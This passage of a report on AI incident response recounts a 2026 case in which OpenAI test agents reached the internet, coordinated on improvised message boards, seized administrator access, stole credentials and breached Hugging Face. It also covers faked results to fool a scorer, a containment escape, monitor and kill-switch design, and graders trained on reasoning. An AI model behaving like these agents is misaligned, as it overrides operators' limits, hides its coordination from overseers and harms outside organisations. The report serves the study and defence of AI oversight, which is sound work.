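| Restrict capabilities | Filter outputs, shorten the text the model can consider at once, or limit how far it can act alone | The remaining functions |
| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or cut off web browsing and other tools | The permitted uses |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model, cut the power to its servers, or destroy it | Only a fallback, if there is one |

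An operator can combine these measures. In one invented scenario, a company raises its hourly cap on prompts, which makes agents built on its model far more useful, and someone uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the cap for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services. In another scenario, attackers use a leaked model to defeat the filters on a commercial one. The company considers keeping its approved customers online, but withdraws the model completely because the attackers could hijack those customers' accounts.

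A narrow restriction works only if the operator knows where the danger comes from. Suppose a service handles 1 million requests an hour, the model searches the web for 5% of them, and 10,000 of those searches lead to bad responses. If all the bad responses come from search, switching it off prevents them and affects 50,000 requests an hour, while a shutdown would refuse all 1 million. But if the bad responses had another cause and the operator took three hours to discover this, users would receive another 30,000 of them. When the harm is serious and the cause uncertain, it is safer to start with a broad restriction and relax it as evidence comes in.

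O'Brien and colleagues divide the work into four stages, which they adapted from cybersecurity:

- In preparation, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets the thresholds that trigger each measure and writes a response plan.
- In monitoring and analysis, staff look for signs of trouble and pass serious cases to whoever can act on them.
- In execution, they apply the chosen measure, move customers to fallbacks and inform the authorities.
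- In recovery and follow-up, they repair the model, restore the service and correct whatever let the problem through.

They recommend giving the whole process one clear owner, perhaps a security operations centre, a team that watches a company's networks around the clock.

### What has to be ready beforehand

Most of the preparation comes down to a switch that works, something to switch to, and a person who may use it.

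The operator has to test the switch on the running system, and keep testing it, because every change to the system could break the switch. After ten successful drills in a row, the switch could still fail up to 26% of the time, by the same 95% bound that applies to clean audits. Getting the bound down to 5% takes 59 successful drills in a row, or just over a year of weekly ones. The switch should also depend as little as possible on the system it stops. If both use the same servers and passwords, an agent that takes control of the system may be able to disable the switch.

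The fallback is usually an older or simpler version, with enough servers to carry the traffic. O'Brien and colleagues also want customers in safety-critical work to have their own fallbacks, such as a less capable model or a human operator. They advise developers to agree with customers in advance, partly through contracts, that the developer may restrict or withdraw a model.

Someone on duty at all hours needs the authority to stop the system without asking a manager first. In July 2025, xAI took at least three hours to disable Grok after its staff noticed the bot's antisemitic posts. It probably makes sense to let many people stop a system but only a few restart it, since a needless stop usually does less harm than a premature restart.

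### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face shows that a company can have warnings, and people to receive them, and still fail to stop a system. It happened in a test environment, where OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to measure how well an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could exploit security flaws. OpenAI had left off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have, and it intended the agents to work in isolation from the internet. OpenAI's technical report attributes most of the intrusion to the research model and says that the incident did not affect customer data or products.

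| Date in 2026 | What people or monitors noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | Let the work continue |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an internal software service crashed, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | Took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
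| 7 July | Nothing new | Resumed the cybersecurity evaluations on a rebuilt service |
| 11–13 July | Nobody at OpenAI noticed the agents breaking into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a breach | Asked, as a customer, whether the breach affected its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC about unusual account activity | Began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC |
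| 20 July | Responders found evidence linking the agents to the breach | Informed Hugging Face and blocked ExploitGym completely |
| 25 July | Nothing new | Stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it |

The decision of 27 June was probably the most damaging. Responders had two weeks before the breach, and they had already identified the agents, the message board and the route through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this alert and the observations in May among the signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The right decision was less obvious then than it is now, because ExploitGym tasks require agents to attack software, so an agent that probes a network can look as if it is doing its job. OpenAI's technical report says that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while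 the accompanying post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that they "should have".

On 5 July staff treated the problem as a damaged service. They closed the known weaknesses, rebuilt the service and reported a flaw to its vendor. The same kind of agents then went back to the same tasks, some of which may have been impossible. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, within about a day of the restart, agents were on the internet again. The people leading the response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant, although one team had seen it in May and the responders of 27 June had linked it to ExploitGym. The rebuild wiped the board only as a side effect, and the agents soon made another.

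The agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, more than eight days before an alert about OpenAI's own systems led the company to stop them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. By then Hugging Face had found the intrusion, announced it and replaced some of the stolen credentials, without knowing that the attackers were AI agents that another company was testing.

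On 19 July, the first stops came five and a half hours after the alert. Two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised it. They then gained administrator control of part of the company's cloud infrastructure. A pause within half an hour of the alert would have come before both events.

Containment took much longer than stopping the runs. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of research models and locked away the weights. On 29 July, they found and shut down another version that had been handling little traffic. A company can stop only the copies it knows about, so it needs a complete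 and current list of all copies before an emergency.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's new rules make pausing the default for the most serious alerts, such as an agent crossing a critical security boundary. Responders are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish that the alarm is false within 30 minutes of being paged. On 27 June the responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so under this rule they would have been expected to pause the work if OpenAI had put the alert in the top category. OpenAI is writing definitions of each severity level, which will determine which alerts the rule covers.

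OpenAI is also specifying who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. A single protocol now covers both security and misalignment and lists the teams that must take part. This should make it harder for one team's observation to go unused, as happened in May. In August, OpenAI was still building a system that automatically ends an evaluation if nobody responds to an alert, and company-wide tools to halt every run of a particular agent, task or type of work.

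An incident on 20 September showed that the automatic stop could not yet be relied on. An internal model escaped its isolation, and the automatic shutdown did not work. A person was reviewing the alert within 18 minutes, but according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. TechSpot does not explain the delay, but the person who acknowledged the alert may have assumed that the system had already stopped the run. An operator can guard against this by having the switch check that output has stopped, and by paging someone again if it has not.

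OpenAI responded by suspending training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models until it had checked its fixes. It also decided to start a fresh training run rather than resume training the model that had escaped.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central tool that tracks the models running across the company's research systems and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. The models also stop if the tool goes down. This design makes a silent failure less likely, but it interrupts research whenever the tool breaks.

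An agent that acts every ten seconds takes three or four actions in 35 seconds, 180 in half an hour and 900 in two and a half hours. The July breach involved about 700 agents, according to Forlini. At that pace, 700 agents would take 126,000 actions in the half hour responders have to decide. An even faster shutdown switch would help very little unless the decision also became faster, which is why OpenAI says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

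### Would the new monitor have prevented the breach?

In August 2026, before publishing the replay described earlier, OpenAI claimed that its monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The monitor would probably have raised an alert, because there were many agents and they often stated what they were doing in the reasoning that the monitor reads. If 50 agents misbehave and a monitor has an independent 10% chance of catching each one, the chance that it catches at least one is 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5%. These agents' chances of being caught were not fully independent, since they were copies of a few models and shared messages, but even a mediocre monitor would have had many opportunities to catch one. The monitor could also have taken more than two days after the agents regained internet access to raise an alert, and still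 have given a day's warning before the breach.

However, as with the later replay, OpenAI had already studied the incident and used it to make the monitor better at catching this kind of behaviour. The claim also leaves out false alarms. A monitor that flags nearly everything would also have caught the July agents, but staff would soon have learned to ignore it.

The main weakness in July was that OpenAI did not monitor the reasoning of the agents in these evaluations. It could have corrected this without hindsight, since it already monitored the reasoning of many models in training and most of its internal coding agents. Extending an existing monitor to the evaluation agents would have given OpenAI a chance to catch the problem, even without the later improvements.

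An alert also has to lead to a stop. Two weeks before the breach, OpenAI got an alert from a different tool, and staff let the run continue. The September escape, which came after OpenAI made its claim, supports the part about detection but undermines any assumption that paging staff is enough. The claim would be more convincing if OpenAI tested the monitor on incidents that its engineers had not seen, published how often it flags harmless work, and sent the alerts to on-call staff who did not know which were real. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an outside account of how the agents behaved, but whether staff would have stopped them in time is a question about OpenAI.

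### Knight Capital's attempted fix

Staff who try to repair a system while it runs can make things worse, as happened at Knight Capital, a large American share-trading firm, on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in an October 2013 order against the firm.

Knight had installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, because a technician missed one. The eighth server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a signal that had once switched that function on, so when customers' orders arrived with the signal, the eighth server began trading with the old code. The part that should have detected when an order was complete no longer worked, so the server kept buying and selling.

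Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the emails were not designed as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, engineers looked for the cause while the servers stayed connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. All eight servers were then running the old code, and orders still carried the signal that activated it. If the servers shared these orders equally, the faulty trading could have grown eightfold.

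Knight made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost more than $460 million, roughly $10 million a minute. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it, and the positions reached about $6.65 billion. The SEC also found that the firm lacked adequate procedures to guide staff in such an emergency.

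Rolling back is usually a good first step, but at Knight Capital the old code was no longer safe with the new orders. An AI operator could make a similar mistake by restoring an old system prompt while leaving new tools that the prompt doesn't cover. The operator should test a rollback with current inputs and settings, not just check that the old version starts. Disconnecting Knight's servers from the market would have stopped the trading even if nobody understood the fault. The equivalent for an AI agent is to cut off its tools and network access before looking for the cause.

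### When a system should stop itself

Knight's position limit could have stopped the trading within moments if it had been connected to the servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest automatic triggers for failures that develop quickly and manual ones for cases that need careful thought or that the thresholds miss. An automatic stop is better than waiting for a person if

p × H > (1 − p) × C

where p is the chance that the alert is real, H is the harm that the system would do before a person responded, and C is the cost of a needless stop. The system should therefore stop itself when p is greater than C / (H + C).

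For an internal test, a false stop might waste $5,000 of computing time, while a real escape could do $1 million of damage in half an hour. An automatic stop is then worthwhile if the alert has more than about a 0.5% chance of being real. For a public chatbot, a needless shutdown might cost users and the operator $2 million, while waiting half an hour before correcting some bad answers might do $500,000 of harm, so the alert would need more than an 80% chance of being real. These sums are invented, and harm to people is hard to put in dollars, but they show why an operator might automate stops for internal tests long before it does so for public products.

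A false stop does less harm when the operator stops only part of the system. In the earlier example of a service with 10 million conversations a day, people receive about 186 alerts a day after two filters, and about 100 are false. Shutting down the service at each alert would make it unusable. Pausing only the flagged conversation would interrupt about 100 harmless conversations a day, or one in 100,000. For agents, the operator can automatically pause a single session when it triggers an alert, and stop a whole group if several sessions trigger the same alert within a few minutes.

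Stopping a system can itself cause damage. An agent halted halfway through moving a database may leave some records in neither place. Freezing an agent, blocking further actions, and keeping its files and logs is usually better than deleting it. Attackers may learn to provoke false stops to take a service offline, and staff who have dealt with several false stops may quietly raise the threshold for stopping or disconnect the switch. An operator should count false stops and share the number internally so that staff debate the threshold openly.

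### Users who depend on the system

Withdrawing a product gets harder the longer people have used it. O'Brien and colleagues cite two early withdrawals: Microsoft removed its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic posts, and Meta removed Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days because it made things up. Few people relied on either. The researchers worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw models that customers have built into their own products, where a sudden shutdown could break applications and, in some industries, cause deaths. A company that withdraws a model as a precaution might also lose customers to a rival that keeps a similar one running.

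OpenAI learned how attached people could become to a model when it released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time. Many users protested, some because they had built their work around the older model and others because they missed its manner, which they found warmer. Within about a day Sam Altman said paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back, and OpenAI restored it for them within days. Altman later said that suddenly removing models people depended on in their work was a mistake.

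OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o as a product decision, not because the model was dangerous, so it could safely reverse the decision. Many ChatGPT users objected even though a newer model was immediately available, so a fallback does not remove the downsides of withdrawing a model. If GPT-4o had been dangerous, the same protests would have pushed OpenAI to restore it before it was repaired. Only a few months earlier, OpenAI had rolled back an update to GPT-4o because it made the model flatter users, so the model's popularity was a poor guide to whether it was good for them.

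The protests did not show how many people were affected. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following month, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That is still hundreds of thousands of people, but a far smaller share than the August reaction might suggest. By then most people had had months to move to newer models, which an emergency would not allow.

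An operator can make a sudden stop easier for users by telling them beforehand that it may happen, letting them export their conversations, and promptly explaining what it has switched off and why. Customers whose work affects people's safety should also practise running without the model, because an untested fallback may fail when they need it. These preparations also protect the operator's judgement, since it is easier to order a stop when the people it affects have an alternative.

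### Weights that nobody can recall

All these measures require control over the computers on which the model runs. In July 2026, OpenAI could move the research model's weights into restricted storage and remove the other copies because it held them itself. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this control, because anyone can download the files and run them on their own machines without further contact with the developer.

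The developer of an openly released model can take the files off its website, but people who have already downloaded them can keep using them and pass them on. The developer cannot block users, limit prompts or filter answers on somebody else's computer. It can release a corrected version, but someone who wants the old behaviour has no reason to install it. A licence may forbid dangerous uses, but a court order against one user does not affect copies held by people nobody can identify. O'Brien and colleagues therefore exclude openly released models from their framework, saying that most of its restrictions cannot be enforced on such models.

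When people use an open model through a cloud company, that company can still restrict accounts, add filters or stop offering the model, and the developer can ask it to do so. This may protect most ordinary users. It does little against someone who runs a private copy to avoid such restrictions, and that person is more likely to be using the model to do harm.

The same permanence benefits users with good intentions. If GPT-4o's weights had been public, nobody could have taken the model away from the people who relied on it. A hospital or a researcher with a private copy can keep the exact version they have tested, whatever the developer decides later, but they have to watch for warnings and install corrections themselves.

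The same problem arises when weights are stolen. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to keep control over access to their models and to be careful about partners that hold copies of the weights. A partner that runs a copy in its own data centre needs its own tested off switch and an agreement about how quickly it will use it.

In the formula for affected responses, the time to repair an open model has no upper limit, because some copies will never receive the repair. The check before release therefore has to be much more thorough than for a hosted model. A developer could first offer the model through its own service for several months, while it can still shut the model down, and publish the weights only after monitoring live use. This monitoring would not reveal every risk, because people keep finding ways to make existing models more capable, by training them further or giving them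 better tools. A model that was safe to publish may therefore become more dangerous later, when the developer can only warn people about it.

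## Investigating an incident and bringing the system back

After an operator stops a system, its customers or staff will soon want it back. Before a restart, investigators have to preserve the records, work out what happened and why, and look for the same fault in other systems. Engineers can then repair the system, test the repair and restore access in stages, under conditions they wrote down beforehand.

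### Records and timeline

Staff should preserve records first, because both repairs and the system under investigation can destroy them. They should copy the logs, transcripts, settings and exact model version to storage that the system cannot reach, and record a hash of each copy so that later changes can be detected. When OpenAI discovered on 5 July 2026 that its agents had taken control of an internal software service, it preserved the service's storage before rebuilding the service. The rebuild cleared the message board that the agents had been using.

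Investigators then put events in order, which can be difficult even with good records. The agents' transcripts from July had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so METR had to estimate them. It checked its method against 20 actions for which OpenAI had retrieved exact times. The start of a timeline also tends to move earlier as investigators learn more. OpenAI's now begins on 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file to the service, three months before the alert that led to the shutdown. A good timeline records what staff knew at each point as well as what the system did, because otherwise their earlier decisions will look careless in hindsight.

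### Cause and trigger

A trigger sets off one particular incident, while a cause makes such incidents likely. If the operator removes only the trigger, the next trigger will set off a similar incident.

Tasks that the agents could not solve triggered the July incident. The hacking test they were taking, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks discussed on the message board, 93% came from those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700). Deleting the unsolved tasks would probably not have removed every trigger, because in May an agent had already tried to break out of its isolation when it could not open the linked files in a spreadsheet task.

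OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original instead and earned a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Attempts to probe off-limits infrastructure became more common during a training run that helped produce the research model behind most of the breach.

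Investigators can test a suspected cause by changing it and running the system again. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how readily agents compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Adding ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt could reduce this tendency by a factor of more than 100. This is good evidence that the lack of those safeguards contributed to the incident. It doesn't rule out training as a cause, because the tendency may return whenever someone runs the model without the safeguards, as evaluators sometimes need to.

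The choice of repair also depends on the agents' motive. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as trying to find solutions online, but METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, which OpenAI's version of the test did not do. Hiding the answers would therefore have done little to stop these agents. A safe way to give up might have helped more. OpenAI is expanding the training that rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping.

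### The same fault elsewhere

Models from one developer share training data, reward signals and software, so a fault in one may well exist in others. OpenAI used AI monitors to search millions of past training and evaluation runs. It found rare cases where agents based on several of its models had learned to communicate through improvised channels when they were supposed to work alone.

The search also has to cover anything the system left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had stored in the software service, and used them to regain administrator access. Shutting down the earlier agents would not have prevented this.

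### Six days at OpenAI

An operator investigating itself has reasons to prefer certain answers, so OpenAI invited three outsiders to examine the July incident. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned. They worked on site at OpenAI for six days over three visits.

The agreement of 29 July set seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they concealed it, how they worked together, and whether the nature of the test contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question to be included. The period under review ran from 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts the researchers saw dated from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded the agents' activity in May, their later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure,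 the effectiveness of the safeguards, and OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs.

The researchers could not question the research model, which OpenAI had locked away, or search the company's systems themselves. They could request data, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

#### Missing and falsified records

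On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts, then another 200 or so. It had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. To estimate how much was missing, the researchers drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the researchers could trace only three of these. With so few cases, the true share that was traceable could have been anywhere from 4% to 48%. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and put the share at roughly 30%.

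OpenAI then collected transcripts more simply, by searching for any agent that had used the main message board. This brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts, which METR estimates contain a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The first selection had depended on what OpenAI already knew to look for, which is a poor way to find out what else happened. Tracing a random sample is a check that takes little effort, and any investigator can do it.

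The researchers also had over 70,000 messages and files from the board. Some records were missing because agents had also communicated elsewhere and because resets of their working environments had erased parts of many transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained actions or results that agents had faked to fool the scorer. All the fakes the researchers found were small and obvious tests, but a more skilful fake would have been harder to find. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control to alter it. METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered the board, but cannot rule it out.

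#### Reading with unreliable help

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average was 2 million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, the whole set held nearly 2 billion words, which would take one person about 65 years to read full-time. AI agents could process the same text in under seven minutes at the highest rate OpenAI allowed.

The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, although they trusted it less than a human researcher and about 5% of the agents in the attack were GPT-5.6 Sol. It made serious mistakes. One copy left out a large amount of data when it drafted a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and GPT-5.6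 Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. Another copy suggested that this account had, if anything, overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the action.

The researchers checked what they could, but GPT-5.6 Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and they often had to rely on it. They did not catch the model lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had. Another developer's model might have had different blind spots, but OpenAI would have had to let that model read confidential records.

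The extra time helped the researchers as much as their access did. "PHASEONE" was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work, but until their third visit the researchers thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects. If the review had ended after the planned two days, it would have been based on less than a third of the relevant activity.

#### Who controls the report

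OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except for a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some context about how the research model was trained and used. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Such a statement is much better than silent redaction, but readers have to trust the reviewers that it is true.

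The limits on the investigation's subject matter are probably a bigger problem than the narrow dates highlighted in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They excluded the question of why staff who had seen warnings let the work continue, and other operators could learn most from the answer. The investigation also left out three items from METR's earlier list of what an independent investigation should cover: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI's own report addresses the last of these, but the reviewers did not see that report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

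METR also acknowledges that its researchers worried a damaging report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions. Giving a regulator or an independent board an unredacted copy would ease the problem, because someone outside the negotiation could then judge what the public version omits.

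### Testing the repair

A repair that blocks the known fault can look successful for a day or two. After OpenAI rebuilt its software service on 6 July, the first three recorded attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. About 35 hours later, an agent got through by another route. By the rule for clean tests, after three failures in a row the agents' attempts could still have a success rate as high as 63%. The rule also assumes that the attempts don't improve, but these agents kept looking for new methods.

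The minimum test of a repair is to recreate the situations that set off the fault. If the fault appeared in 10% of replays before the repair, engineers need 29 clean replays to show with 95% confidence that it has become less common. If it appeared in 1%, they need 299. Engineers should also set aside some of the recorded incidents while designing the repair, then test the repair on those.

The conditions for returning the system to use should be set before the tests begin. They should cover who may use it, which tools it may have, what evidence would justify wider access and what result would end access. For example, an agent that escaped its sandbox might first go back to ten trained users, without network access, while someone reviews every session. If it escaped again, it would be withdrawn without further debate.

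After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI approved each kind of work separately, with limits on the environment, network access and prompts, and with required monitoring and review. Approval for one evaluation did not cover others, even lower-risk ones. In late August some research was slowly resuming, but the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company tested its safeguards in smaller runs. This approach was far more cautious than the 7 July restart, which came two days after staff found the compromised service.

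### A long-running model goes back to work

OpenAI had already faced a similar decision about the persistent model that posted its results on GitHub against instructions. On 20 July 2026 it announced that it had withdrawn the model from internal use. The withdrawal must have happened earlier, because by that date staff had been using the model again for several weeks.

Before restoring access, OpenAI turned the observed failures into new evaluations, added the monitor that follows whole sessions, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained this one to retain them. After the replays described earlier, OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention since then.

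In the newsletter thezvi, Mowshowitz praises the company for withdrawing the model and publishing the reasons, but objects to bringing the model back. The new safeguards mostly catch attempts to get around restrictions, which the model apparently still makes. Mowshowitz doubts that forgotten instructions were the real problem, and argues that if such attempts are frequent, the right response may be to abandon the training run and start again.

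The disagreement depends on how often the model attempted something forbidden before and after the changes, which OpenAI's post does not report. Suppose the model makes 100 attempts a month and the safeguards miss 5% of them. Halving either the number of attempts or the miss rate would reduce successful attempts from five a month to 2.5. But a more capable successor may evade the monitor more easily, and then a low rate of attempts is the better protection. OpenAI's decision seems defensible for limited use by staff who can stop the model, but it would be a weak basis for releasing the model to the public.

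The report of no serious circumvention also applies only where the monitor was running. On the day OpenAI published the post, its responders were linking the Hugging Face breach to agents in an unmonitored evaluation. Restoring a system also doesn't undo what it did earlier. OpenAI quickly closed the model's GitHub submission, but other participants in the benchmark had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

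### Reasoning graded by accident

Sometimes an operator discovers a fault in how a deployed model was trained, with no sign that the model has misbehaved. OpenAI tries not to give the graders used in reinforcement learning a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought, or CoT), because the model may learn to leave out anything that lowers its reward. OpenAI built a tool to detect this mistake, ran it on past training, and found that graders had received the reasoning of several released models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the training episodes.

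To look for damage, OpenAI compared the scores of graders that could see the reasoning with those of graders that could not, and found no clear difference. It also tracked a measure of how well monitors can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning, which stayed fairly constant during the affected training. As a smaller check on the cause, it retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the fault and found the same score. It did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

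OpenAI shared a draft of its findings with outsiders before publication. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. The reviewer judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the discovery raised about deploying the models. The evidence makes a large, easily measured effect unlikely.

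A small effect could still matter. Even two graders that cannot see the reasoning will sometimes disagree if their instructions differ slightly. If they disagree on 3% of episodes, OpenAI's comparison could miss a further 1% caused by the reasoning. In the reviewer's example, the model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader marks it down only in those. That is 1.5% × 0.1% of all episodes, or 15 in a million (the review gives ten times this, apparently by mistake). Over a very large training run, this might teach the model not to mention such goals, while the general monitoring score stayed the same.

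The reviewer estimated a chance of about 3% that the models had learned to suppress signs of such goals, or something similarly worrying. In several OpenAI experiments, grading of this kind did not noticeably change the reasoning, and all but one of those experiments used more graded samples than any affected released model. But the experiments measured other properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, and rare admissions may respond differently. OpenAI also keeps the total amount of training secret, so outsiders cannot work out how strong a tiny effect could become.

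How convincing the evidence is therefore depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. OpenAI's conclusion looks very reasonable if the missing information supports the company, but the reviewer calls the evidence "absolutely not convincing" for someone who suspects that OpenAI selected it. OpenAI answered the most important of the reviewer's questions by adding information to its post before publication.

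None of this is a strong reason to withdraw the models. The reviewer expects their reasoning would still usually reveal an attempt to do damage. The more lasting risk is that OpenAI has lost evidence about its models' goals, and that later models trained on their output will inherit the problem. An operator in this position can keep the model in use, treat harmless-looking reasoning as weaker evidence than before, and be careful about using the model's output for training.

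Preventing a repeat is difficult. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed some of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning to the reward process, and a separate one that exposed about 8% of the reasoning of Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. Scanning all training runs, as OpenAI did, is more likely to find such errors than repairing only the run where somebody happened to notice one.

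### Reporting before the answers are in

The law may require a report long before an investigation ends. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

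The July incident shows what a company might know by such deadlines. The deadlines in the table are counted from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the breach, regardless of whether each law would have applied.

| Time allowed | Report due | State of the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (New York) | 23 July | Staff believed they had shut down every model in the family, but one version was still running |
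| 5 days (EU code, cybersecurity breach) | 25 July | That version was still running, and OpenAI was only now stopping all training of the research model |
| 15 days (California) | 4 August | The outside reviewers had transcripts covering about 30% of the attack, and did not yet know how much was missing |
| No legal deadline | 26 August | After 37 days, OpenAI and METR published their full reports |

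A report after three days can usefully cover which system is involved, who may be affected, what the operator has shut down and what others should do to protect themselves. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about stolen credentials, the two companies compared their evidence and realised that they were investigating the same incident, which they could do without knowing why the agents had done it. At that point, a report on the cause would have been mostly guesswork, and the claim that every copy had been shut down would have been wrong.

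Early reports should separate what staff have confirmed from what they suspect, and give a date for the next update. The EU code works roughly this way, with an initial report, further reports at least every four weeks, and a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. A single early deadline without follow-up would encourage companies either to say very little or to commit to an explanation too soon.

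Reporting deadlines also depend on someone recognising the incident. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders saw no need to stop the run. If they also saw nothing to report, a 72-hour limit would have made no difference. Operators may have a reason to delay deciding that an incident has occurred, since that decision can start the reporting period.

Some worrying behaviour doesn't clearly fit the legal categories. In an incident separate from the breach, OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a disused German-language wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the EU code's deadlines cover security breaches and serious harm, and that the wiki incident was not clearly either. OpenAI had treated it as another example of misalignment. After it became public, the company conceded that it was "past time" to set standards for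 disclosing such behaviour.

OpenAI's existing *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal duties under California's law and the EU code, and deals with severe risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. On 16 September 2026, the company added a voluntary scheme for behaviour that may be less serious. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out what OpenAI will disclose and how, and came with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the company is also introducing a process for staff to report safety issues internally.

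That internal process may matter more than the public one, because the people who handled the July outage never learned what a team had observed in May. The public scheme can reveal near misses that no law covers, early enough for other developers to check their own models for the same fault. But OpenAI decides what qualifies, and outsiders can't object to a missing report if they never hear of the incident.
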